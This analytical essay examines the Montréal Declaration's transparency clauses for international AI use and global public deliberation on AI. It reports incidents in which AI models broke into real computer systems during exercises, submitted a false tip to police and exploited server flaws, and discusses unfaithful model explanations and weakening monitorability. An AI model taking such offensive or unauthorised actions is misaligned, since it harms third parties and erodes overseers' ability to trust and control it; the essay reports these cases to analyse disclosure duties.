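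A serious weakness of the clauses on explanation and disclosure (5.1, 5.2 and 5.8) is that they cover only decisions that an AI system makes. International bodies mostly use AI for advice, and clause 9.2 requires them to leave the final decision to a human. Read literally, the three clauses would hardly ever apply to an organisation that follows clause 9.2. A ministry could have a model write every brief and owe nobody an explanation, because the minister signed the decision.

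The principle's statement supports a broader reading, because it requires AI systems in general, not only those that make decisions, to "meet intelligibility, justifiability, and accessibility criteria". It makes more sense to apply the clauses to advice as well, and to ask for more explanation when the advice has more influence on the result.

### Understanding a system and justifying a decision

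Intelligibility is a property of a whole system. According to the Montréal Declaration's glossary, a system is intelligible when someone with the right expertise can understand how it works, including its mathematical model and what determines that model. Clause 5.1 requires only that the system be intelligible to its creators.

Justifiability applies to individual decisions. The glossary calls a decision justified when there are "non-trivial reasons that motivate this decision" and someone can communicate them in natural language. Clause 5.2 adds that this should be a language users or affected people understand.

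A system can meet either standard without the other. If a relief agency sends food to districts in alphabetical order, anyone can understand the system, but alphabetical order is a trivial reason to feed one district before another. A language model might instead recommend the district where a survey found the most hunger. That reason is good and easy to state, even though the model's creators cannot trace how its billions of learned numbers led to the recommendation.

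Whether a language model can satisfy clause 5.1 depends on how well its creators must understand it. They know the mathematical operations it performs and how they trained it. If that is enough, almost every system satisfies the clause. If they must be able to explain why a particular input produces a particular output, current language models fail, and the clause would bar them from any decision that affects a person's life. A workable middle position would require the creators to know where the system tends to fail and to show by testing which inputs change its output.

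Under clause 5.2, a machine's justification for a decision should make the most important factors transparent and "take the same form as the justification we would demand of a human" who made the same kind of decision. The standard therefore varies with the kind of decision. We expect a judge to give written reasons that a higher court can review, and an analyst to cite sources, but a minister who declines to join a peacekeeping mission may need to say only that it is not in the national interest. Because people often accept thin reasons from officials in foreign policy, the clause may require little explanation from machines in that field.

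People, like models, misjudge the causes of their own choices, so unreliable explanations are not a new problem. But a model can reasonably be held to a higher standard than a minister because its decisions are easier to test. An agency can rerun a model with one diplomatic cable removed and see within a few minutes whether the decision changes, which is impossible with a minister.

### What a justified country brief would contain

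Suppose a foreign ministry gives a language model 60 reports on a country at war and asks whether to suspend its aid programme in the north. The model recommends suspension, citing a rise in attacks on aid convoys. This answer leaves out most of what a minister would ask a human analyst, though she may still find it convincing.

| What the minister needs | Fluent but inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
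| The main factors | "Security is deteriorating." | Nine attacks on convoys in May and June, compared with two in March and April |
| The evidence | "Multiple sources confirm this." | Links to the five reports that describe the attacks, with dates |
| Evidence against | None | Seven of the nine attacks were on one road, and another route is open |
| What is missing | None | No report comes from the area that rebels hold |
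| Confidence | "Highly likely" | A probability, with the model's record on similar questions |
| Instructions | None | The question staff asked, including any instruction to put the safety of the ministry's own employees first |

The last row matters because clause 5.2 mentions "parameters" as well as factors. If an official told the model to put staff safety first, that instruction may explain the recommendation better than anything in the 60 reports. Disclosing it would give affected people something specific to dispute. Residents of the north, for example, might accept that convoys face danger but still object that the ministry gave no weight to their clinics.

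People in the north also need a version in a language they read, and probably a shorter one. Translation is now cheap, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out.

### Why a fluent explanation may be wrong about its own source

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. A language model can write an unfaithful explanation without any intent to deceive. When a user asks for its reasons, the model generates more text that fits the conversation so far, including the answer it already gave, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons match the computation that produced that answer. Training may make explanations less faithful by rewarding those that people find persuasive. Text that a model writes before its answer, often called its reasoning, can also leave out something that influenced the answer.

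The Declaration's wording suggests that an unfaithful explanation, one whose reasons did not influence the decision, does not count as a justification, even if those reasons are good. The glossary requires reasons that "motivate" the decision, and clause 5.2 requires the factors "shaping" it.

An agency can test an explanation by changing the input. For the country brief, staff could run the model 50 times on all 60 reports, because its answers vary, and then repeat this with some reports removed. Suppose the results were as follows:

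| Input | Runs that recommend suspension |
|---|---|
| All 60 reports | 44 of 50 |
| Without the reports on convoy attacks | 43 of 50 |
| Without a cable in which the ambassador favours suspension | 12 of 50 |

The model's explanation mentions only the attacks, but removing the reports of those attacks hardly changes its answer. The ambassador's opinion affects the answer far more. The minister may believe that the ambassador and the model are giving her independent advice, when the model is mostly repeating the ambassador's opinion.

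The test can mislead when the reports contain two reasons that would each be enough for suspension, because removing one may change nothing even though both played a part. Staff should therefore also remove reports in combination. They cannot try every combination of 60 reports, so they would have to choose the ones they suspect matter. An explanation may still be incomplete if it passes the test, though failing is good evidence that something is wrong.

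Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used a similar method to study a more serious case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The paper examines four incidents in which the company's models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. To test whether the models attacked because they believed the targets were imaginary, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistaken belief about the simulation cannot be the whole explanation. The test involved a hacking exercise and is weak evidence of how often explanations in political briefs are unfaithful,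 but it shows why an investigator should test a plausible explanation before accepting it.

Mentxaka and colleagues warn that explaining a model's output does not show what would happen if someone changed a policy. For example, a conflict model may forecast more deaths because grain prices have risen, and a faithful explanation will show this. A ministry would be wrong to infer that subsidising grain would prevent deaths, because the fighting may have caused the high prices. To justify the subsidy, it would need evidence that compares places with and without one.

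### Who can inspect a private model

Under clause 5.3, the code of public and private algorithms must always be accessible to "the relevant public authorities and stakeholders" so that they can verify and control them. Clause 5.5 requires the code of decision-making algorithms used by public authorities, except dangerous ones, to be open to everyone.

Inspectors can learn much about a fixed rainfall rule by reading its code, but very little about a language model. The program that runs a large model can be quite short, while the model's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training, the instructions it receives and the documents it can search. Access to "code" would therefore be of little use unless inspectors could also test the version that officials use, with the same settings.

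Clause 5.7 requires that people be able to verify "at all times" that a system does what its makers programmed it to do and what its users use it for. Such verification is becoming harder for advanced systems because several properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute.

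The relevant authority is fairly easy to identify when a national hospital buys software from a domestic company. It is much harder when, for example, a UN agency in Geneva uses an American company's model to write briefs about Sudan, because at least five bodies have some claim to be that authority.

| Possible authority | Why it might be relevant | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A government body in the supplier's country | It can regulate or press the supplier. | It may know nothing about the agency's use of the model. |
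| The country that hosts the agency | The agency's staff and offices are there. | International organisations usually have legal immunity, and UN documents are inviolable. |
| The agency's own auditors | They can see what staff asked and what they did with the answers. | They can examine the model only if the contract allows it. |
| Member states | They fund and govern the agency. | Some may be parties to the dispute in the brief. |
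| The affected country's government | It is responsible for the people concerned. | It may be attacking some of them. |

The Declaration does not define "relevant", but clause 5.3 says the purpose of access is verification and control. This suggests that an authority is relevant if it can check the system or act on the result. Several bodies could then qualify. A technical institute would examine the model, the agency's auditors would check how staff used it, and the affected country would examine the consequences. If that country's government is a danger to its own people, the agency could rely on the word "stakeholders" to give access to an independent group that those people trust.

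National institutes already do some of the technical work. According to a UK government factsheet, the AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tests leading AI systems before and after deployment and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. AISI has also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026. An international agency could ask to use such results to learn, for example, whether a model helps people attack computers, but it probably couldn't learn from them whether the model misreads Sudanese politics.

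### What secrecy and contracts allow

A supplier may want to keep its model secret for commercial reasons. Clause 5.3 applies to all private algorithms, so a supplier cannot refuse access by claiming a trade secret. But only authorities and stakeholders need access, and the clause allows the supplier to make inspectors sign a confidentiality agreement. Clause 5.5 is stricter because its only exception is for dangerous algorithms. An agency would therefore breach it by promising to keep a decision-making algorithm secret for purely commercial reasons. A supplier could answer that its model only gives advice, an argument that the word "decision" also allows elsewhere in the principle.

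A complete justification could reveal state secrets, such as an informant's identity. People generally let a minister withhold a source's name, and they can accept the same omission in a machine's brief. The ministry could publish the factor, "a credible warning of an attack on the northern road", and withhold where it came from. But a ministry could also use this secrecy to hide that it had no good reason. A reviewer with security clearance should therefore see the full version, including the test results, and state publicly whether the published reasons match it.

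For the rest, much depends on the contract. Before an international agency starts using a private model, it would do well to secure four terms:

- Its auditors may test the exact version that staff use, with the same instructions and settings.
- The supplier keeps records of past versions and gives notice before it changes the model.
- The supplier reports a suspected fault within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, even if its own review is unfinished.
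- The agency may pass that report to member states and affected people, leaving out only details that would help someone exploit the fault.

A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company. Several UN agencies buying together would have a better chance. If a supplier still refused, the Declaration would be a reason not to use its model for any decision that affects people's lives, however well the model performed.

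### The false murder tip and the duty to report faults

An incident in Philadelphia shows how much can go wrong before the duty to report begins. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the city's police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. The company had set it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description.

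Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change.

The tip had little effect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator.

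Under clause 5.4, the discovery of errors, "unexpected or undesirable effects", breaches and leaks "must imperatively be reported" to the relevant authorities, to stakeholders and to those affected. The false tip was clearly an undesirable effect, even if the model followed the letter of its instructions, and the relevant authority was not in doubt. Whether Anthropic met the clause depends on when the duty to report began.

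| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its records | 72 |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 or 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. But clause 5.4 applies only from discovery, so it covers the last nine or ten days of the delay and not the first 72. Because the duty to report depends on what a company discovers, one that looked less carefully would have had even less to report.

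The delay of nine or ten days is easier to judge. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. A company has some reason to check what happened before alarming the police, and clause 5.4 sets no deadline. But a short notice on the first day would have let the police find and delete the tip, and the explanation could have followed. An investigator who believed the tip could have questioned an innocent person during those nine days.

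Clause 5.7 covers the earlier period better, because an organisation that can verify at all times what its system does should notice a false statement to the police within hours. The clause still has a loophole, because the written instructions allowed form submissions and a check against them might have passed the tip. The check has to compare the model's actions with what its operators would have wanted, which is harder to automate.

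The scale of testing also makes checking difficult. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a person about 83 years of full-time work. An earlier, smaller search had missed an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. In practice, people can verify systems at this scale only with the help of other AI systems, which also make mistakes. Preventing an action takes less work than checking for it afterwards. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

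Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited flaws on servers and reached data without paying a fee. Some cases involved American government websites. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it named none of the organisations, both to protect their systems and because they asked it not to. This seems a reasonable way to satisfy clause 5.4, which requires reports to particular people. Clause 8.5 calls for public sharing of errors in dangerous sectors, and a general description can meet it without showing attackers which systems to target.

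Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing cases that outsiders might never have discovered. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". The objection is fair, because Anthropic found the faults, judged how serious they were and chose what to publish.

An equivalent incident abroad would be harder to handle. Suppose a model submitted false testimony to a UN inquiry into killings by a government's soldiers. The supplier should tell the inquiry at once. Although the government is a public authority and the killings took place on its territory, the supplier should not tell it about the incident, because doing so might reveal what real witnesses had said. The supplier and the agency would need to agree on this in advance.

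Public databases of incidents can help others learn from such cases, but they are no substitute for telling the people concerned. An April 2026 entry in the OECD's database, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), concerns laboratory findings in which no real harm occurred, and it would not warn any reader about their own case. The entry carries a notice that the database does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

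### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Clause 5.8 gives "any person using a service" a right to know whether an AI system made a decision that affects them. This wording excludes many of the people most affected by international decisions. A family in Adamawa that receives cash before a flood is arguably using a service. Neighbours who are missing from the social register and get nothing are not using one, though they have more reason to ask how the system works. Someone in Sudan whose clinic closes after a foreign ministry reads a conflict forecast is not using one either.

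Clause 5.2 is wider, because it includes those "subjected to the consequences" of a system's use. An agency could combine the two and tell everyone affected, whether or not they are clients. For a flood plan, it could explain on local radio, in the local languages, that a computer forecast triggers the payments, who chose the threshold and where to complain. When a conflict forecast affects millions of people, individual letters would be impractical, but a ministry could still publish a list of the systems it uses and the kinds of decision they inform.

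Under clause 5.9, people should be able to tell easily whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person. AISI's RealityTest, released in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech. The test is useful for an aid agency that runs a telephone line for flood victims, but passing it would not be enough to meet the clause. A caller who has to ask whether she is speaking to a machine cannot identify it easily, so the agency should make sure callers are told at the start.

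The clause protects someone who contacts an organisation's chatbot, but not an organisation contacted by somebody else's AI. In Philadelphia, the police ran the service and the model posed as a member of the public. UN bodies that invite written comments from the public face the same risk, and the fifth principle offers them no remedy. Clause 2.6, which warns against imitating people in ways that cause confusion, comes closer to offering one.

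### Open research and dangerous algorithms

Clause 5.10 calls for all AI research to be open, whereas clause 8.2 favours restricting algorithms whose misuse would be both dangerous and highly probable. The clauses conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory can publish its research methods, results and failures while withholding the model. Anthropic similarly released a transcript from one hacking incident so that others could build on its analysis. AISI has likewise opened only parts of the software behind its evaluations.

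It is harder to say when the danger is great enough to justify restricting access to an algorithm. Clause 8.2 requires a high probability of misuse, which gives odd results for rare disasters. Suppose one algorithm has a 90% chance of a misuse that kills ten people, and another has a 5% chance of a misuse that kills 10,000. The expected deaths are nine and 500, yet clause 8.2, read literally, supports restricting only the first. Clause 5.5 handles the second case better, because "a high risk of serious danger" can cover both the probability and the size of the harm. Clause 8.1 also calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses, but sets no threshold.

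Uncertainty about the risk is an argument for waiting, because a developer can release an algorithm next year, but nobody can take it back once people have copied it. Secrecy also harms people, though. If only rich states can use a forecast of violence, the people it concerns may be the last to hear about it. Restriction also gives a supplier a respectable excuse to keep critics away from a poor product.

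Clause 5.3 offers a partial answer because it has no exception for dangerous algorithms. An organisation that withholds one from the public must still open it to the relevant authorities and stakeholders. If an armed group might use a local conflict forecast to choose targets, an agency could publish the method, the accuracy and the totals for each country, and show the detailed map only to reviewers and trusted local groups. The public could not then check individual predictions, so the agency should release the old maps once they are no longer dangerous.

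### What Obvia's guide leaves out

Obvia's reflection guide reduces the ten clauses to four questions: whether designers and users can understand the system, whether government inspectors can understand it, whether citizens can deliberate on its aims and limits, and whether the team has planned to report faults quickly. These correspond roughly to clauses 5.1, 5.3, 5.6 and 5.4, in that order.

The word "quickly" improves on clause 5.4, which has no time limit. But the guide's question covers only security breaches, data leaks and operational errors, and omits "unexpected or undesirable effects", the phrase that best fits the Philadelphia tip. A team whose model had done what its instructions allowed could truthfully say it had no operational error to report.

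The guide's questions under this principle do not cover clauses 5.5 and 5.7 to 5.10, which concern public access to code, verification, notice of an AI decision, chatbots and open research. The guide covers some of this under other principles. It asks under autonomy whether the team monitors the accuracy of the information its system spreads, and under prudence whether the team has mechanisms to ensure reliability, but neither question requires that anyone outside the team be able to check.

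The guide's most important omission is justification. It has a question about whether people can understand how the system works, which is intelligibility, but none about whether anyone can give good reasons for a particular result. The intelligibility question also covers only designers, users and inspectors. The ministry with the 60 reports could answer "a lot" to that question because its analysts know how language models work, even if they could not tell anyone in the north why the aid had stopped.

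## Public deliberation about AI across borders

Under Clause 5.6 of the Montreal Declaration, citizens should have "the opportunity and skills to deliberate" on the social parameters, objectives and limits of use of public AI systems that significantly affect their lives. This gives the public a say before decisions are made. A ministry could explain perfectly why it had stopped its aid, but people would hear the explanation only after the decision.

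The word "skills" adds a duty, often missing from public consultations, to teach participants enough about a system to discuss it. The meaning of "public" is less clear. Google's flood model belongs to a company, but a UN fund uses it to release public money. It seems better to decide whether a system is public by its use than by its owner, since an agency could otherwise avoid the clause by buying its models instead of building them.

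The Montreal team uses "deliberate" in a fairly precise sense. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for participants from Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal, distinguishes deliberation from two other ways of involving citizens. In a consultation, organisers collect opinions that people already hold. In a deliberation, people exchange arguments to reach a collective decision, and may change their minds. In co-construction, they take part in the whole process of creating something. Clause 5.6 requires only the opportunity to deliberate. It does not give anyone a vote or oblige a public body to reply, so an agency could comply even if it ignored the discussion it hosted.

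### Who the citizens are

The word "citizens" clearly means the city's residents when a city buys a traffic system, but it could mean Germans, Sudanese people or both when a German ministry uses a conflict forecast to decide on aid to Sudan.

One view is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The main argument is that people have a claim to influence what happens to their own lives, wherever the decision-maker is. For example, a Sudanese family may lose its clinic because of a decision whose cost a German taxpayer will hardly notice. The Declaration gives this view some support, since clause 5.2 requires decisions to be justifiable to those who bear the consequences.

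Who is affected depends on the options under discussion. If the ministry considers moving the money from Sudan to Chad, people in Chad are affected too, and so is anyone else who might have received it. At its broadest, the principle would include nearly everyone in the world. A workable version would cover only people who face a serious and foreseeable effect.

Another answer is everyone who is subject to the deciding body's rules. They are owed a say because that body claims the authority to command them and can punish them if they disobey. This boundary is also much easier to draw. It works well for the European Union, whose regulations bind people and companies directly, but poorly for foreign aid. Germany gives a family in Sudan no orders when it closes a clinic there, so the people with most at stake would have no place in the discussion.

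The third answer leaves the matter to states. Governments have the authority to negotiate for their people. Unlike a meeting of farmers, they can also carry out what they agree. Equality between states also protects small countries from large ones. But it represents individuals very unequally. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Some governments have never won a free election, and in a civil war the government may be attacking the people it represents.

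The most sensible reading of clause 5.6 is that seriously affected people deliberate, and the states or the agency decide and give reasons. The clause offers a discussion but no vote, so inviting a Sudanese farmer takes no vote away from a German. States already deliberate with one another, so the clause would add nothing if it included only them.

### How the Montreal method reached UNESCO

The team behind the Declaration has tried cross-border deliberation. In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and by May 2020 a group of experts had written a first draft. UNESCO then held a consultation through an online survey, regional meetings and deliberative workshops. Algora Lab and Mila, Quebec's AI institute, ran the workshops under the name Open Dialogue on AI Ethics. Mila and the governments of Quebec and Canada provided funding.

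The fullest account of the project is *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (2021), by its organisers Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues. One of them, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, led the drafting of the Declaration. The organisers first planned to meet people in person, but they moved most of the project online because of the pandemic. Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* announced some 60 workshops in 25 countries. In the end, 611 people from 54 countries took part in 48 sessions, which ran from 15 July to 10 August 2020 according to Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020).

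The sessions had two formats. The 37 full workshops lasted two and three-quarter hours and had 287 participants, an average of just under eight per workshop. The other 324 people joined 11 "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar, which lasted about two hours and averaged 29 people. With the time shared equally, each person in an average délibinaire could have spoken for at most about four minutes.

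Noiseau and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter format let people express opinions but did not fully allow them to revise their preferences or reach a common decision. By their standard, the 53% of participants who used this format took part in something closer to a consultation than a deliberation.

Local facilitators made the project possible in so short a time. The organisers found them through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks. The facilitators helped recruit participants, led the discussion in a language the group shared and wrote a summary afterwards. The organisers trained each facilitator individually and assigned two team members to answer questions.

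*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a separate guide to hosting a workshop, allows facilitators one hour for training and two and a half for preparation. That is not much time for someone who has to introduce AI, manage disagreements and stay neutral. But a local facilitator could probably tell when a polite silence meant disagreement, which someone in Montreal might have missed.

### The scenarios and the three tests

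A full workshop began with introductions. The facilitator then presented one of seven themes, such as data access, education or the environment, and read out an illustrated scenario about AI in everyday life. Participants spent five minutes writing down the values and ethical issues they saw in it. The group collected these on a shared online board and chose three priorities.

Next, the facilitator read out UNESCO's draft recommendations on the theme. Participants rated them alone, explained their ratings to one another and tried to agree on a collective rating. They applied three tests, each with three grades:

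- **Relevance:** does the recommendation suit the situation in the scenario?
- **Sufficiency:** does it deal with the main ethical problems?
- **Applicability:** could someone put it into practice there?

The group then had an hour to criticise, amend or completely rewrite the recommendations.

A recommendation can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, UNESCO's first version recommended that states encourage research on the use of AI in teaching. In a scenario where an AI system had marked a pupil's essay wrongly, this recommendation would be relevant and a ministry could easily apply it, but it would be insufficient because the pupil needs a way to appeal.

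The results for sufficiency need some caution. Noiseau and colleagues define it as the ability to answer the key ethical questions, but the facilitators' guide defined it for participants as "proportionate". A recommendation can be proportionate and still leave a problem unsolved, so two groups that chose the same grade may have meant different things.

Participants sometimes went beyond the scenario. Kids Code Jeunesse's *KCJ hosts UNESCO Youth Open Dialogue on AI Ethics* describes a session in which young Canadians discussed AI and the environment. They also proposed policies on climate and land justice for First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities, and the final report included these proposals.

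### Who took part and what they criticised

Women made up 49% of participants, and 41% of those who answered a survey afterwards said they belonged to a marginalised group. In other respects the participants were very unlike the world's population. University graduates made up 73% of participants. People aged 18 to 34 made up 65% of survey respondents, and no respondents were aged 65 to 74. People without an internet connection could not take part. Recruiting facilitators through universities and professional networks probably increased the bias towards graduates.

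The organisers reply that they were looking for arguments on which people converged through reasoned discussion, not a representative sample. This is a good answer up to a point, because an argument is no worse when a graduate makes it, and one participant may notice a flaw that thousands of survey respondents miss.

Noiseau and colleagues report that some common positions emerged across cultures, but the pattern was clearest in countries that held several sessions and whose participants had similar levels of education, social class and knowledge of AI. This weakens the case for trusting the convergence, since the participants may have agreed because they were similar. An older farmer without a degree, for example, might have raised an objection that nobody else in the group had considered.

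The most serious criticism came from a session for Indigenous people from several countries, held on 11 August. (The paper gives the year as 2019, evidently a slip for 2020, since UNESCO's draft did not exist in 2019.) Participants called UNESCO's consultation tokenistic, and the organisers accept that this was also true of the Open Dialogue to some extent. Some believed that UNESCO had fixed the agenda in advance and that the results were predetermined. They also objected to the session's late date, and asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples properly from the beginning.

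The dates support the complaint that the session came late. UNESCO's experts started revising the text in August and finished a new draft by 7 September, 27 days after the session. The organisers acknowledge that they knew of no earlier UNESCO consultation on AI specifically with Indigenous peoples, and they accept that a text written without Indigenous peoples' views constrained the discussion. They say they tried to include very critical opinions in their report and would have held more such sessions if they had had more time. More time and more sessions would have helped with the lateness, but UNESCO's experts would still have chosen the subjects and written the text.

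The organisers took other steps to include people who might go unheard in a mixed discussion. They held two sessions for women and non-binary people and supported one for the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people in Canada. They also encouraged facilitators to record disagreements that a group could not resolve.

### What changed in UNESCO's text

UNESCO revised its text considerably after the consultation. The *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), from May, has 111 numbered paragraphs, while the September draft, available in English as the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has 141. Noiseau and colleagues say the Open Dialogue contributed actively to this second version, and they highlight five emphases. Comparing the two drafts shows whether the wording moved toward each of them.

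| Emphasis the organisers highlight | May 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal power between countries | Mentions global inequalities and monopolies | Adds that the most technologically advanced countries have "an obligation of solidarity with the least advanced" |
| Local context | Already mentions local customs and different cultural ideas of fairness | Adds countries' differing readiness and people's access to AI in the languages they choose |
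| Overlapping forms of discrimination | Lists groups that need attention | Has longer lists and a policy area on gender, but never uses the word "intersectional" |
| Information and the media | Describes disinformation but recommends little about it | Adds recommendations on hate speech, disinformation and reporting about AI |
| Emotions and relationships | Does not mention them in its advice on teaching | Adds the "emotional and social aspects" of relations between teachers and students |

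The new wording is well documented, but there is little record of where it came from. UNESCO's *Avant-projet de recommandation sur l'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) reports more than 800 online replies, more than 500 people in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops (the organisers' figure is 611). The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments. Any of the five changes could have come from the survey, the regional meetings or the experts. The case for the Open Dialogue's influence is strongest for the passage on emotions in teaching, because the match is close and the subject is unusual in AI guidelines, and weakest for overlapping discrimination.

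The May version called for AI governance to invite representatives of Indigenous communities. The September draft replaced this with "inclusive" in its list of requirements for governance. Elsewhere, it added calls for Indigenous communities to participate in environmental AI systems and in monitoring, and for AI to help preserve Indigenous languages and knowledge. Nothing suggests that the August session caused the removal of the explicit invitation, though its participants could reasonably have been disappointed.

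Some later accounts overstate the workshops' influence. The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* presents the final Recommendation as the result of the participants' report and the experts' work, but omits the rest of the consultation and the member states, which commented on the September draft. According to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 193 states adopted the final text in November 2021. Noiseau and colleagues were more careful, writing before the adoption that it remained to be seen whether the final version would keep the participants' perspectives.

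The same page describes the method as co-construction, but it was deliberation at most by Algora Lab's definition, because the experts had written a full draft before any workshop began.

In October 2020 Algora Lab invited facilitators, participants and the public to discuss the changes to the text. This follow-up was good practice, and many consultations omit it. A public table showing each proposal, UNESCO's response and any new wording would have been better, because anyone could have used it to trace the workshops' influence.

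### Larger and longer attempts

Later projects have improved on the Open Dialogue in different ways. According to Democracy Without Borders, "We, the Internet", which the organisation Missions Publiques started in 2017, brought together more than 5,500 people in 77 countries to discuss the future of the internet. That is about nine times as many participants as the Open Dialogue had.

The Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021–22 had a stronger link to political power because European institutions organised it, which gave participants an official body to address. It included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, according to a commentary in Fortune (2023). Participants also shared a parliament and courts, whereas people in Sudan affected by a German decision share neither with Germans.

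A global assembly on food and climate in 2026 came closest to a representative worldwide deliberation. The organisers used a lottery to find participants, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* on the German site buergerrat.de. An algorithm picked points on a world map, weighted by population and slightly favouring regions threatened by climate change. Local organisations found potential participants near each point, and the organisers chose 105 of them. Democracy Without Borders reports that they came from 60 countries.

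The assembly's members met online for 14 sessions of three hours each, or 42 hours per person. If everyone attended throughout, the assembly had about 4,400 hours of participation, compared with about 1,400 for the Open Dialogue, which had nearly six times as many people. With that much time each, members can hear experts disagree, think about it for a week and come back with a new objection, which is hardly possible in an afternoon.

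A worldwide lottery is still a poor way to choose people for a decision about one country. Sudan, for example, has roughly 50 million of the world's 8.2 billion inhabitants, so a simple random sample of 105 people would have about a 53% chance of including nobody from Sudan. For a decision on aid to Sudan, the organisers would need to draw most participants by lottery from people living there and Sudanese refugees.

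Deliberations specifically on AI have been smaller. A student assembly at the 2025 Paris AI summit had nearly 70 participants. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland that produced 20 proposals in November 2025, accompanied by a survey of 734 residents. The Swiss assembly had the advantage of involving only one country and one language. No worldwide assembly chosen by lottery seems to have deliberated on AI yet.

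The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports 4,000 participants over two days, but it was a conference of plenaries and workshops for governments and organisations. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* found that women and Indigenous peoples were insufficiently represented, which had also been one of the main weaknesses of the much smaller Open Dialogue six years earlier.

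Campaigners disagree somewhat about the remedy. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and has sent recommendations to the UN for its next Dialogue. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, favours an assembly independent of both national governments and the leading AI companies. Independence would keep governments and companies from controlling the agenda, but they could also ignore the results more easily. If an independent organiser ran the assembly and governments committed beforehand to respond to its results, it would have some protection against both problems.

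### Using AI to help people deliberate

Language models could make cross-border deliberation much cheaper. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, lists translation, moderation, summarising and help with writing as possible uses, but considers this potential largely unrealised. With good translation, a farmer in Adamawa could argue directly with an official in Geneva, each in their own language.

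Summaries are riskier than translations because, as Reber points out, researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary that must reflect every opinion in a political debate. If 45 sessions support a proposal and three reject it because it would endanger their participants, a model might summarise the result as "broad support". That would be true but would omit the most important point, the danger to those participants. Each group should therefore approve the summary of its own position, and organisers should publish the objections in full.

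Reber also complains that many digital platforms offer improved surveys instead of deliberation. An agency could use a model to sort a million comments in an hour without any of the commenters exchanging arguments. This may be useful, but it does not satisfy clause 5.6.

### The gap between guidance and practice

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. Documents from 26 of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to rebalance power over decisions, and the study quotes clause 5.6 as an example.

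The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Only 4% of respondents said they involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. For people affected by a system they don't use, the figures were 11% and 32%. Teams were no more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

Companies also tended to involve outsiders too late, mostly to test prototypes and usability after managers had chosen the system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees described setting objectives together with users or other affected people, which is the subject of clause 5.6. Eight of the ten saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what outsiders might tell it. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad publicity.

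The study covers commercial development, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages may not hold for a UN agency. Still, agencies often buy or borrow models that companies have already built. If an agency starts deliberating when the product arrives, the supplier will already have made many of the choices in clause 5.6.

### When deliberation legitimises a decision already taken

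Critics object that public deliberation can make a settled decision look democratic. Noiseau and colleagues discuss this objection and recall a consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant insisted that the technology served only to control living things for private profit. The organisers eventually excluded this person, who would not listen to opposing arguments, and called the episode a failure of recruitment. If organisers remove people who reject a technology, the remaining participants will be those who want to manage it.

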